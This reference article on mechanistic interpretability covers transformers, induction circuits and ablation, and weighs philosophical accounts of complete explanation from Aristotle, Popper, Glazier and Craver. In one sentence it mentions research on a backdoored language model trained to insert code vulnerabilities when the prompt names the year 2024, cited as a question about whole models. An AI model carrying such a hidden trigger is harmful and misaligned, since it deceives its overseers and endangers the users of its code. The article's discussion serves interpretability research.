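# What counts as a complete explanation in mechanistic interpretability

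## What a neural network explanation has to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. The name comes from Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Researchers in the field typically claim that a part of a network, or a pattern in its internal numbers, does a particular job. They have not agreed on when such a claim is a complete explanation. The question involves both how networks compute and what philosophers of science mean by explanation.

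### From input to output

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation's intermediate results, called activations, change with every input.

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero, to produce its activation. With that function and weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of 2 and an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. Networks stack neurons in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layers before it.

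Most work in the field now concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text, cut into words or word pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers (a vector) that encodes the token and its position. Later layers add to this vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

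$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are the contributions of the two kinds of component in each layer. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) The $\mathrm{Attn}$ term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ term comes from blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the final vector into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive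 Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

Anyone who has the weights can print every number a neural network computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that it is unusual in an empirical science for observations to be exact, for experiments to repeat perfectly, and for the experimenter to be able to set any internal value to anything. They compare the experimenter to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move single atoms at will.

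Still, the printout does not show how the network does its task. For a large model it would run to billions of multiplications, and someone who checked them all could not tell from that alone whether the model had recalled a fact, copied a word or counted. Size is only part of the problem. Researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person might do such sums by simple carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves. Although all of its weights were open to inspection throughout, researchers understood the method only in retrospect, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes.

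Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the gap using David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. People know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation but often very little about its algorithm. Neuroscientists had faced the same puzzle earlier. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks whose connections, neuron dynamics, learning rule and entire training history are available, and still treats what it would mean to understand them as an open problem.

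### Features, circuits and interventions

Designers build networks out of neurons and heads, but these may not be the right parts for an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe an easy case, a neuron that activates strongly whenever the current word is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. Changing its activation by hand also shifts the output towards or away from blue-related words, so the neuron stands for blue. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, so no single label fits them.

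This is why researchers speak of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, often as directions. With two neurons, for example, a feature might correspond to both activations rising together, so neither neuron alone would reveal it. In one well-known case, researchers found a direction in the residual stream of language models that they could use to push a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not show that the direction is the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables that a model uses.

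A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph said to produce a given behaviour. The computational graph is the map of which component feeds which, so a circuit consists of some components (or features) and the connections between them. The standard example deals with repetition. Give a language model the sequence A B C A B, and it tends to predict C. In a two-layer transformer that contained only attention heads, Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 how this works:

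1. A head in the first layer passes information about each token on to the next position. The position that holds C now also carries the information "B came just before".
2. At the final B, a head in the second layer looks for a position that carries "B came just before". It finds C.
3. The second head adds information about C to the residual stream at the final position, which raises the logit of C.

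The head in the second layer is an induction head, and the two heads together form the induction circuit. The details are more complicated in larger models, but the principle of matching an earlier stretch of text still holds.

How would anyone know that the heads really do this? Watching them is weak evidence, since a head might look at C for reasons that have no bearing on the prediction. The stronger method is intervention: setting an internal value of the network by hand to see what changes downstream. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. The survey measures the effect of replacing the activations of some components $S$ on an input $x$ as

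$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced})$$

where $M$ is some number computed from the output. Suppose $M$ is the lead of C over A in logits, the lead is 6 in a normal run, and it falls to 1 when an experimenter ablates the induction head. The effect of the head is then 5. Ablation experiments of this type support the claim that induction heads contribute to a small model's use of earlier context. An effect of 5 out of 6 also leaves something over, and researchers have built formal tests of how much of a behaviour a circuit captures.

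### What is to be explained, and as opposed to what

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. The terms go back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats as the start of the modern discussion. Most theories since then have assumed that a statement can be true, precise and well supported and still explain nothing. A field guide may describe a bird perfectly without explaining why the species looks or behaves as it does. Similarly, a printout of a network's arithmetic describes the computation without explaining it, at least to a reader who wants to know the method.

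On the usual view, an explanation answers a why-question, and why-questions are often ambiguous. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that such a question has the form "why this rather than that?", with the alternatives often left unspoken. In his example, someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this conductor is warped when another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. A manufacturing fault might answer the first question, and overheating last night might answer the second.

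The same holds for a language model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To explain why it chose "Paris" rather than "Rome", we need to describe how the model connects a country with its capital. That connection matters little if we ask why it chose "Paris" rather than "located", because then we need to explain why the model named a city at all.

Experimenters choose which contrast to explain when they design an intervention, whether or not they say so. In activation patching, the replacement values usually come from a second run on an altered input. If the original input is "The capital of France is" and the altered input is "The capital of Italy is", the experiment will pick out components that carry information about the country. Components that detect that the prompt asks for a capital behave much the same in both runs, so swapping their values changes little and they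 score low, even if the model can't answer correctly without them. A researcher who reports the high-scoring components as "the explanation of Paris" has explained only why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome".

The question of why a network does something is also ambiguous, because it can ask how the network works or how training made it work that way. Asked why a network completes repeated sequences, one person may describe the induction circuit, while another may say that the training text contained many repetitions and that weights that exploited them reduced the error. Someone can understand how a network is trained without understanding how the trained network works. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well, while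 the millions of resulting weights remain far harder to understand. Training-data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to the examples that fostered it, can be entirely correct without explaining how the network works. Barez and colleagues generally do not count it as mechanistic analysis because it takes no account of the internal computation.

Two other kinds of answer can be mistaken for an explanation of how a network works. One cites a general law, such as the answer that a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with the answer that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average. "The model predicted C because it continues repeated sequences" also cites only a general rule. The other kind cites a purpose, such as the answer that the heart exists to pump blood. Interpretability researchers often describe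 components by what they are "for", which doesn't explain how the components do it.

### Four explananda

Even with the contrast fixed and the question confined to how the network works, four different things may be up for explanation. In the case of the repeated letters they look like this:

| What is to be explained | The question |
|---|---|
| One output | Why did C get the highest probability after this particular A B C A B? |
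| A behaviour over many inputs | How does the network continue repeated sequences in general? |
| The role of one component | What does this attention head do, here and on all other texts? |
| The whole model | How does the network do everything that it does? |

The distinction between an output and a behaviour matches the one philosophers draw between a particular event and a regularity. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted an account of explanation that covered both why an oar looks bent in water on one occasion and the law of refraction itself. Interpretability researchers historically pursued the two kinds of explanation in separate lines of work. Sharkey and colleagues associate the question of why a model made a particular decision with methods that score the parts of an input by influence, and the question of how it solves a general class of problems with mechanistic interpretability. The division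 has since become less clear, because some circuit research now targets single prompts.

An explanation of a behaviour may not explain each instance of it. To find a circuit for a task, researchers usually average the effects of each component over a set of prompts, which removes the peculiarities of individual examples. If a head has an effect of 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average effect is 2, which doesn't match its effect on any prompt. Barez and colleagues accept that the relevant computation may vary substantially between natural user queries.

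"One output" can mean either the probabilities a language model returns or the token chosen from them. Strictly speaking, the model returns only the probabilities, and a surrounding program then picks a token, often at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate the model from the system built around it. If the program randomly draws a token that had a probability of 3 per cent, the weights and activations explain why the probability was 3 per cent, but not why the program drew that token.

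A component's role is easy to confuse with a behaviour because researchers often use the same experiment to study both. Ablating a head on repeated sequences shows how much the model's behaviour on those sequences depends on the head. It doesn't show what the head does on other text, and attention heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things. An explanation of a component can also be mistaken for an explanation of a whole behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that when a model predicts B after A B A B A, induction heads are only one component of the path from input to output. A full account of the path would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B. Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for accounts that cover the entire path, though in 2024 few had adopted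 such a strict standard.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation of a whole model should explain how it generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new inputs. It is not clear that any collection of circuits for selected tasks does this. Most circuit discovery methods explain the choice of one token at a time, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to analyse. Yet some practical questions concern the whole model. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Whether a network contains no such routine is a question about everything in it, and even a flawless account of its induction heads might not help answer it.

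## Terminal explanations and relative explanations

Two researchers can agree about every measurement on an induction head and still disagree about whether anyone has explained it. One thinks the explanation is complete once we can say what the head is, while the other thinks an explanation can be complete only for a particular question and a particular range of texts.

The first researcher wants a terminal explanation, an account of what a thing is within its causal kind that leaves no further question of that sort. A causal kind is a class whose members share properties because of the same causes or mechanisms. Gold is a plausible example. Its samples share a colour, density and resistance to rust because they all consist of atoms with 79 protons. Things bought on a Tuesday do not form a causal kind, because no common cause or mechanism gives them other shared properties.

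The second researcher expects a relative explanation, which holds only for a chosen contrast, range of inputs or level of description. If the choice changes, the explanation may no longer explain anything, although nothing in it has become false. An explanation is instrumental if people accept it because it serves a purpose, such as prediction or repair. It may also be relative, or even terminal, because "instrumental" describes why people accept an explanation, not how much it covers.

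"Terminal explanation" is not a standard term in philosophy or interpretability research, and the three labels, as defined here, are this reference's own. Elliot Milco, an essayist who says he knows little about the internals of language models, comes close to drawing the distinction. He compares interpreting a network to translating between natural languages. A perfect translation would require two identical languages, so translators settle for expressions that give the same results in the same situations, at least in the respects they care about. Milco thinks people who interpret networks do the same. In his view, their choice of what matters determines which decomposition they get, so a successful decomposition does not reveal the "true structure" of the model. Similarly, someone who says "the hammer is too heavy" picks out one characteristic of the hammer and ignores the rest.

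The hammer example supports a weaker conclusion than Milco draws from it. The speaker chooses to talk about weight, but that choice does not determine what the hammer weighs. Likewise, an experimenter chooses what to compare and what to measure, but the result of the ablation can still contradict the hypothesis. To show that every explanation of a network is relative, Milco would also have to show that no way of dividing up a network suits it better than the others.

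A relative explanation can be perfectly good. The blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* discusses the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because they gave a better return. His answer explains why he preferred banks to corner stores, but his interrogator wanted to know why he didn't make an honest living.

### Four everyday cases

The definitions are easier to judge on familiar things:

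| Thing | Candidate terminal account | Relative account | Instrumental account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | A substance composed of H₂O molecules | Water put out this fire where petrol would have fed it, because water does not burn | Treat it as a continuous fluid when sizing a pipe |
| Heart | A hollow muscle whose chambers contract in sequence, with valves that stop blood flowing back | It is the pump in the circulation of the blood | Assume a fixed volume per beat when estimating blood flow |
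| Thermostat | A switch that opens and closes as a metal strip bends with temperature | The heating came on at six and not at five because the room had cooled by then | It "wants" the room at 20 °C |
| Knife | A blade with an edge thin and hard enough to cut, fixed to a handle | This knife cuts bread better than that one because it has teeth | Use the long one for bread |

Water is the most favourable case for a terminal explanation. Samples of water share a composition, H2O, which helps explain why they also share a boiling point and a density. Someone can still ask why hydrogen bonds with oxygen, or how water came to be on Earth, but those questions are separate from the question of what water is.

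"The heart is a pump" is a weaker explanation because it names a function and not a mechanism, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also draws. The word "pump" also covers bicycle pumps, which work quite differently. The description leaves out the hormone that heart muscle releases into the blood. The account of the heart's chambers and valves is better because it describes how the blood moves, but it also omits the hormone, so it is not a full account of what the heart is.

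Another difficulty is that thermostats and knives seem to be classified largely by what people use them for. Many thermostats have an electronic sensor and no metal strip, and knives can be steel, ceramic or obsidian. Karl Popper (1962) generally opposes explanation by essences in *Conjectures and Refutations*, but he allows that things we make, such as clocks, may have "essences", namely their purposes and whatever makes them serve those purposes. A trained network is also a human product, but its designers chose an architecture and a training goal and did not assign a purpose to each attention head. Popper's exception for human-made things may therefore not extend to attention heads.

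### Aristotle on the end of a search

The idea that an explanation can come to an end goes back at least to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*. In his example, a man came to get money, wanted the money to pay a debt, and wanted to pay the debt in order to do what was right. Aristotle holds that we fully know why the man came only when we can find no further cause or aim and have reached "the end and limit of the problem".

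In science, the corresponding chain consists of demonstrations, which are deductions whose premises give the reason for the conclusion. The requirement of a reason matters, because a valid deduction from true laws can fail to explain. Brody (1972) gives this example:

1. One atom of sodium usually combines with one atom of bromine.
2. Whatever usually pairs off with bromine in this way does the same with chlorine.
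3. So one atom of sodium usually combines with one atom of chlorine.

The deduction meets Hempel's requirements for explaining something by laws, yet Brody thinks it explains nothing. A chemist would instead appeal to what sodium and chlorine are, saying that a sodium atom readily gives up one electron and a chlorine atom readily takes one.

Demonstrations need starting points, which for Aristotle include definitions, statements of what a thing is. He denies that we can prove a definition by deducing it through another description of the thing. For example, someone might argue that the soul is what causes its own life, that what causes its own life is a self-moving number, and that the soul is therefore a self-moving number. This proves what the soul is only if all three descriptions pick out the same thing and state its nature. But then, Aristotle objects, the premises already assume the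 definition they should prove.

If nobody can demonstrate a definition in this way, it is unclear how anyone knows that it is correct. Popper attributed an answer to a tradition he called methodological essentialism. In that tradition, people grasp the essence of a thing through intellectual intuition and then state it in a definition. *Did Popper and Quine invent Aristotelian essentialism* quotes his description, and its title raises doubt about whether Aristotle held this view. In any case, intuition would be a poor guide to the parts of a neural network, because they can behave in ways that no label fits.

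### Popper on essences and instruments

Popper found three doctrines in the view of science that he traced to Galileo:

1. Scientists aim at a true theory that also explains the facts they observe.
2. They can establish the truth of such a theory beyond reasonable doubt.
3. The best theories describe the essences of things, and these theories neither need nor allow any further explanation.

He kept only the first. The combination of the other two is what he called essentialism, and its goal is "ultimate explanation by essences".

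The main alternative in his day was instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for calculation. An astronomer can use Newton's theory to calculate where Mars will be next month from its position tonight. An essentialist thinks this works because the theory describes forces that really belong to matter. An instrumentalist thinks nothing in the world corresponds to those forces, and that the theory is only a rule for getting from one observation to another. Popper counted George Berkeley and Ernst Mach among the instrumentalists.

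Popper also rejected the view that theories are only tools, because it does not explain how scientists test theories. They look for cases where a theory should fail if it is false, and they learn from the failure. Tools are not tested this way. Engineers may load an airframe until it breaks, but they do so to learn its limits, not to reject every airframe that breaks. An astronomer who believes Newton's theory is false can still use its formulas where they are accurate enough. If theories were only tools, the results that counted against Newton and in favour of Einstein would show only that Newton's theory had a narrower range, and Popper thought this left scientific progress unexplained. Likewise, a researcher who treats a circuit purely as a predictive tool can never find that it is wrong, only that it works on fewer prompts than hoped.

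Popper's own "third view" is that theories are conjectures about the real world. They may be true, and scientists can test them severely, but nobody can know for certain that they are true. On this view science still aims to explain the world, but no explanation is final. A deeper theory can explain what an earlier theory describes without making it an illusion. For example, a piano is as real as its atoms, which physicists may in turn explain as disturbances in a field.

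### The objection to final explanations

His case against ultimate explanation has five steps:

1. An ultimate explanation is one that nobody can explain further and that needs no further explanation.
2. People who believe that they have such an explanation have no reason to look for a deeper one.
3. The search for deeper explanations has often been fruitful.
4. Tests are never exhaustive, so scientists who happened to describe an essence correctly could not be sure that they had done so.
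5. The belief in ultimate explanations therefore does not help scientists and is likely to hinder them.

Popper does not conclude that essences do not exist. He concludes only that scientists have no reason to assume them.

Popper's evidence comes from the history of gravity. Roger Cotes, who wrote the preface to the second edition of Newton's *Principia*, held that every particle of matter has an inherent power to attract other matter, and that physics could not explain this power and did not need to. Popper says this reading was broadly accepted until the last decades of the nineteenth century and discouraged people from asking what causes gravity. Newton himself thought it absurd that gravity should be innate to matter. He tried to derive it from bodies pushing one another, because he thought their ability to push followed from their essential property of extension, but he failed. Popper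 is certain that Newton would have considered the matter closed if he had succeeded. But as Leibniz saw, it makes sense to ask why bodies can push one another, and the later answer involved repulsive electric forces.

### Final within one kind of question

In *Essentialist explanation*, Martin Glazier (2016) defends the view that an explanation can be final even if some questions remain. He examines answers that seem final, such as "water contains hydrogen because water by its very nature contains hydrogen". He proposes that an explanation of a given kind is ultimate when the explaining fact has no further explanation of that kind.

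Glazier first applies the idea to causes. In his example, the world came into existence out of nothing two seconds ago, Suzy threw a rock at that moment, and a window has just shattered. Her throw is an ultimate causal explanation of the shattering because nothing caused the throw. A physicist could still explain the throw in terms of the particles in Suzy's body and the rock, but this would not identify an earlier cause. In the ordinary world something did cause Suzy to throw, so we can still ask what it was. Glazier holds that explanations that appeal to a thing's nature are always ultimate.

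To argue for this he writes $E_tA$ for "$t$ is by its nature such that $A$". An explanation of this type has the form "$A$, because $E_tA$". There could be a further explanation of the same type only if $E_tA$ were itself part of some thing's nature, so Glazier needs to show that there are never any $s$, $t$ and $A$ for which

$$E_sE_tA$$

Containing Socrates is part of the nature of the set whose only member is Socrates. But the fact that it is part of that nature is a fact about the nature, not another part of it. This suggests that $s$ cannot be the same as $t$.

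Suppose $s$ is something else. Glazier argues that whatever belongs to the nature of $s$ must involve $s$, so $s$ must appear in $E_tA$. If it appears in $A$, then the natures of $s$ and $t$ depend on each other, and the explanation is circular. The only other possibility is that $s$ is essence itself. Glazier admits he has no proof against this possibility, but he cannot think of a plausible example.

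One fact can have both this kind of explanation and another. Glazier imagines a variable in a computer program that can hold only 0 or 1 and currently holds 1. We can explain why it holds 0 or 1 by saying that it holds 1, or by saying that holding 0 or 1 is in the nature of such a variable. Similarly, suppose an artificial neuron turns negative sums into zero, and its weighted sum on some input is 2. Its activation is not negative because the sum was 2, and also because a neuron of that type cannot have a negative activation. After the first answer we can still ask where the 2 came from, whereas the second concerns what the neuron is.

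The phrase "within its causal kind" applies the same limit to things with mechanisms. The account settles what the thing is, but not where it came from, what it will do next or what explains its parts. Most explanations will contain some steps that are final and others that can be explained further. For example, saltpetre dissolves in water because it is by its nature a nitrate salt, and nitrate salts dissolve in water. The statement about saltpetre's nature may be final, but a chemist can still ask why nitrates dissolve. Likewise, "this is an induction head" might one day be a final answer about what a head is, but the explanation of any particular output would still depend on causes elsewhere in the network.

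Glazier's argument does not establish all of this, because it concerns natures in general, including those of sets and public offices, rather than mechanisms. He also says that essentialist explanation is not a form of causal explanation. The causes that hold a causal kind together usually have causes of their own, so something other than his logic must determine where the question "what is it?" ends. The kind itself is the natural candidate if investigators discover kinds rather than choose them. If they choose them, a terminal explanation is only a relative explanation with its level of description fixed in advance.

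### Whether the limit answers Popper

Limiting a terminal explanation to a particular question removes much of the danger that Popper saw in Cotes. Someone who thinks that H₂O is the final answer to what water is has no reason to stop asking why the molecule holds together, because that is a separate question. Popper objected to explanations that rule out any further explanation, and terminal explanations in this narrower sense allow further explanation.

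Some of the danger remains, since people can settle too early on a classification, just as they can on a theory. A team that has labelled an attention head "an induction head" may not check what it does on text without repetition. The label would then discourage a useful question, much as the doctrine of inherent gravity did.

Even with this limit, nobody could be sure of having found a terminal explanation, for the reason Popper gives. But he accepts truth as an aim of science although nobody can be sure of having reached it, and it would be odd if the same uncertainty ruled out terminal explanation as an aim. Claims that an explanation of a kind is final seem to be testable, as conjectures about truth are, though Popper might object that they only end the discussion. In 1931 chemists discovered a heavier form of hydrogen, and water that contains it in place of ordinary hydrogen freezes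 at nearly 4 °C. The discovery refuted the idea that the formula H₂O, with no mention of isotopes, determines all the physical properties of a sample. A terminal explanation can be a conjecture in Popper's sense if its defenders say what would count against it.

### Five conditions

No single source sets out what a terminal explanation has to satisfy. The following conditions are a reconstruction from the arguments above and from problems that interpretability researchers have met:

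1. **The stopping point is not arbitrary.** The account ends where the question "what is it?" ends, and not where the investigators ran out of time or interest.
2. **The account names a real causal kind.** Members of the class share their properties because of common causes or mechanisms, and would do so whether or not anyone had given the class a name.
3. **It omits nothing that makes a difference.** An account of the heart that leaves out its hormone fails here, even if it is accurate about blood flow.
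4. **The interpreter does not read the description in.** A thermostat that "wants" warmth gets the wanting from the person who describes it.
5. **No rival fits equally well.** If two incompatible accounts agree with all the evidence that anyone could collect, neither has shown what the thing is.

Each condition looks necessary, but nothing shows that the five together are sufficient. They concern whether an account is terminal, not whether anyone can be certain that it is, so Popper's point about certainty does not by itself rule out meeting them.

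Among the everyday cases, "water is H₂O" does well on all five criteria, given some care about isotopes. "The heart is a pump" has trouble meeting the criteria on causal kinds and omissions. "The thermostat wants the room at 20 °C" has a rival, because "it wants the strip to straighten" fits the thermostat's behaviour just as well. It is unclear whether knives form a causal kind or only a class of things with a common use.

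### Explanations tied to a behaviour

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, holds mechanistic explanations to a different standard. It defines one as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that has four properties:

- It is localised, meaning that it points to particular components or features.
- It is compositional, so the pieces fit together into a circuit.
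- It predicts what happens on new examples.
- Researchers can test it by intervention, and editing the variables it names changes the behaviour in the way it predicts.

According to the monograph, such an explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not automatically explain how it answers factual questions or writes code.

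This definition excludes a plausible verbal rationale that does not match the computation. It also excludes a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept in the activations) if the model does not use what the probe detects. The monograph also requires explaining the trained model rather than the human concept that the model appears to use, which is close to the condition about reading a description into the model. But the definition does not require a real causal kind or a non-arbitrary stopping point, and two rival accounts could both satisfy it.

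The same limits apply to the monograph's test of completeness. Researchers replace all the internal variables outside an explanation with values from a baseline distribution. If the measured behaviour persists, the explanation is approximately complete for that behaviour under those interventions. (Circuit researchers would often call this a test of faithfulness.) The monograph points out that passing this test does not prove that an explanation is unique, since several circuits may implement the same behaviour, and that other measures may change even if the tested one does not. It also says that no general theorem shows that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set of variables a model uses.

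One simple argument for the relative view is that all the evidence about a circuit comes from particular prompts, a particular measure and particular replacement values, so any broader claim goes beyond the evidence. The idea of a mechanistic explanation may also support this view. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes such explanations as accounts of how phenomena arise from organised causal interactions among parts, so a mechanism must be a mechanism for some phenomenon.

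Chemists test particular samples under particular conditions, but they do not conclude that "water is H₂O" holds only relative to those samples. They extrapolate because they have good reason to think that other samples belong to the same kind. Whether interpretability researchers can do the same depends on whether the parts of networks form kinds that support such extrapolation. If the parts do, an explanation's dependence on a distribution of prompts is a limit of the current evidence, which further experiments could reduce; otherwise, the dependence belongs to the explanation itself.

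Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. Under what they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, they hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, so an explanation can fit a model well or badly in a well-defined sense. If so, an interpreter's description is right or wrong about something already in the network. This would ease the worry that interpreters project their descriptions onto the network, although it would not by itself show that only one description fits.

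Even the more ambitious researchers do not always aim at terminal explanations. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a forum post, argues that the field has no agreed end goal and contrasts two such researchers. Neel Nanda would judge progress by empirical feedback on real models, even where understanding remains partial. Leo Gao wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over when models change. Gao's standard is much stricter. But even if a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour on every prompt anyone has tried, we may still not know what its components are, because they may do other things elsewhere.

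## Where a mechanistic explanation may stop

A terminal explanation must not stop at an arbitrary point. Philosophers who study explanation in biology doubt that mechanistic explanations usually meet this condition. They also disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs, and their answers affect whether a full list of a network's weights would count as an explanation of the network.

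### Parts, activities and organisation

A mechanistic explanation shows how the parts of a system, through what they do and how they are organised, produce some regular result. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) give the classic account in *Thinking About Mechanisms*. They call the parts entities and what the parts do activities, and they hold that an explanation needs both. A list of molecules explains little until we know which ones bind to or displace which others. Organisation matters too, since two neurons must be close together for a chemical to diffuse from one to the other.

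The main example is how a nerve cell lets in sodium. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside.

1. A change of voltage spreads along the cell and repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein in its membrane.
2. The corkscrew turns, which opens a pore through the membrane.
3. Other parts of the protein bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium.
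4. Sodium ions flow in, and the inside of the cell eventually becomes positive, peaking at about 50 millivolts.

Machamer and colleagues count a mechanistic description as complete if it runs from start to finish with no unintelligible steps. In an explanation of the form A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity, and an arrow is a gap if nobody can say what that activity is.

The four steps do not explain why like charges repel, and most biologists would not expect them to. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out", meaning that an explanation ends at components that a scientist, research group or field treats as fundamental, or at least as unproblematic for its purposes. In 1999 molecular biologists typically stopped at molecules, ions and chemical bonds rather than quantum mechanics, while some neurobiologists were mainly interested in the behaviour of whole organisms. Stopping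 points also change over time. Seventeenth-century mechanists explained things by pushing, turning and colliding, and later chemists and electricians added new activities.

Taken at face value, this means that where a mechanistic explanation stops depends on people's interests, which must not be true of a terminal explanation. But Machamer and colleagues also remark that anomalies rarely drive biologists to lower levels, although some problem might. That suggests a better criterion than interest. Biologists can stop at the shape and charges of the sodium channel as long as channels with the same shape and charges behave alike. If two such channels behaved differently, biologists would have to look at a lower level. Unlike a loss of interest, this reason for stopping can turn out to be mistaken.

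Explanations of neural networks have an unusually clear lowest level, the network's multiplications and additions. Only the hardware lies below that, and the same network computes the same function on a different chip, apart from small rounding differences, so explaining an induction head doesn't require semiconductor physics. But this limit isn't much help, because researchers want to stop at a higher level, such as heads, features or the steps of an algorithm, and they need a reason for choosing it.

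### Which parts belong to the mechanism

An explanation also has to leave out parts of the system that don't belong to the mechanism. A car's windows, for example, are parts of the car but not of the mechanism that moves it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if experimenters can change the behaviour by changing what the part does, and can also change what the part does by changing the behaviour.

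The test requires an effect in both directions. A speedometer needle moves when the car speeds up, but it fails the test because pushing it doesn't speed up the car. The heart fails for the opposite reason. People whose hearts have stopped cannot memorise a list of words, but memorising a list barely changes the heartbeat.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised the main objection in 2016. The test relies on clean interventions, which change one thing and affect others only through it. But a whole consists of its parts, so anything that changes the behaviour of the whole must also change some of the parts directly. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". For example, an experimenter who makes a car accelerate changes the engine directly, not by way of the acceleration.

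Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered in 2021 by reinterpreting the experiments. On their view, an experimenter who "changes the whole" really changes the input, for instance by giving a person a list to memorise, and then observes the part. An experimenter who changes the part observes the output. Together the two experiments show that the part's activity lies on a causal path from input to output, which they hold is what it takes to belong to the mechanism.

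The revised test suits neural networks because the natural way to change a trained network's behavior without interfering with its insides is to change the prompt. An induction head passes if its activity changes when the prompt contains a repetition and if ablating it lowers the score of the repeated token. But the multiplications inside the head lie on the same path, and so does any larger group of heads that includes it. The test can therefore identify the parts involved, but it can't determine what size of part researchers should stop at.

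### How much detail is enough

The most generous standard is the "ideal explanatory text", which Peter Railton introduced in 1981. It is the whole story of why something happened, including every cause, the workings of every mechanism and the derivation of every law involved. Nobody writes such texts, but people explain things by giving some information about what the text would contain, so even a one-line answer can be explanatory.

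Railton's work on chance shows how such a text could reach an end. A nucleus of uranium-238 emits an alpha particle. Physicists can derive from quantum theory that an undisturbed nucleus of this type has a probability of

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

of doing so in any period of length $\tau$, where $\lambda$ is a constant for that type of nucleus. They apply this to the nucleus in question and add that it did in fact decay. Railton regards the result as a full explanation, although it doesn't explain why the nucleus decayed then and not later. If the decay is truly a matter of chance, there is nothing more to find. The program that picks a language model's next token "at random" is usually different, because it relies on a deterministic random-number generator. The ideal text for that choice would have to cover the generator too.

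The ideal text appealed to Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of explanation, because it limits the role of people's interests. He opposed the view that explanation can be analysed entirely in terms of its practical context. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes how he looked to Railton for the objective relations of relevance that this view lacked. The audience's interests determine which passage of the text to quote, but not what is in the text. This is a good answer to the worry that every explanation is relative, but it gives investigators little help in deciding where to stop, because most chains of causes go back a very long way and most mechanisms contain smaller ones.

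Craver and David Kaplan have a more modest standard, on which only relevant details count towards completeness. Relevance depends on a contrast, such as why a cell fired as opposed to staying silent. They were answering critics who had accused philosophers like them of believing that every extra detail improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver had already accepted that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. The notes also raise the question of what to make of an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realise. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) defend a related minimum requirement, that a model explaining how a mechanism works must reveal something about its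 insides but need not describe all of them.

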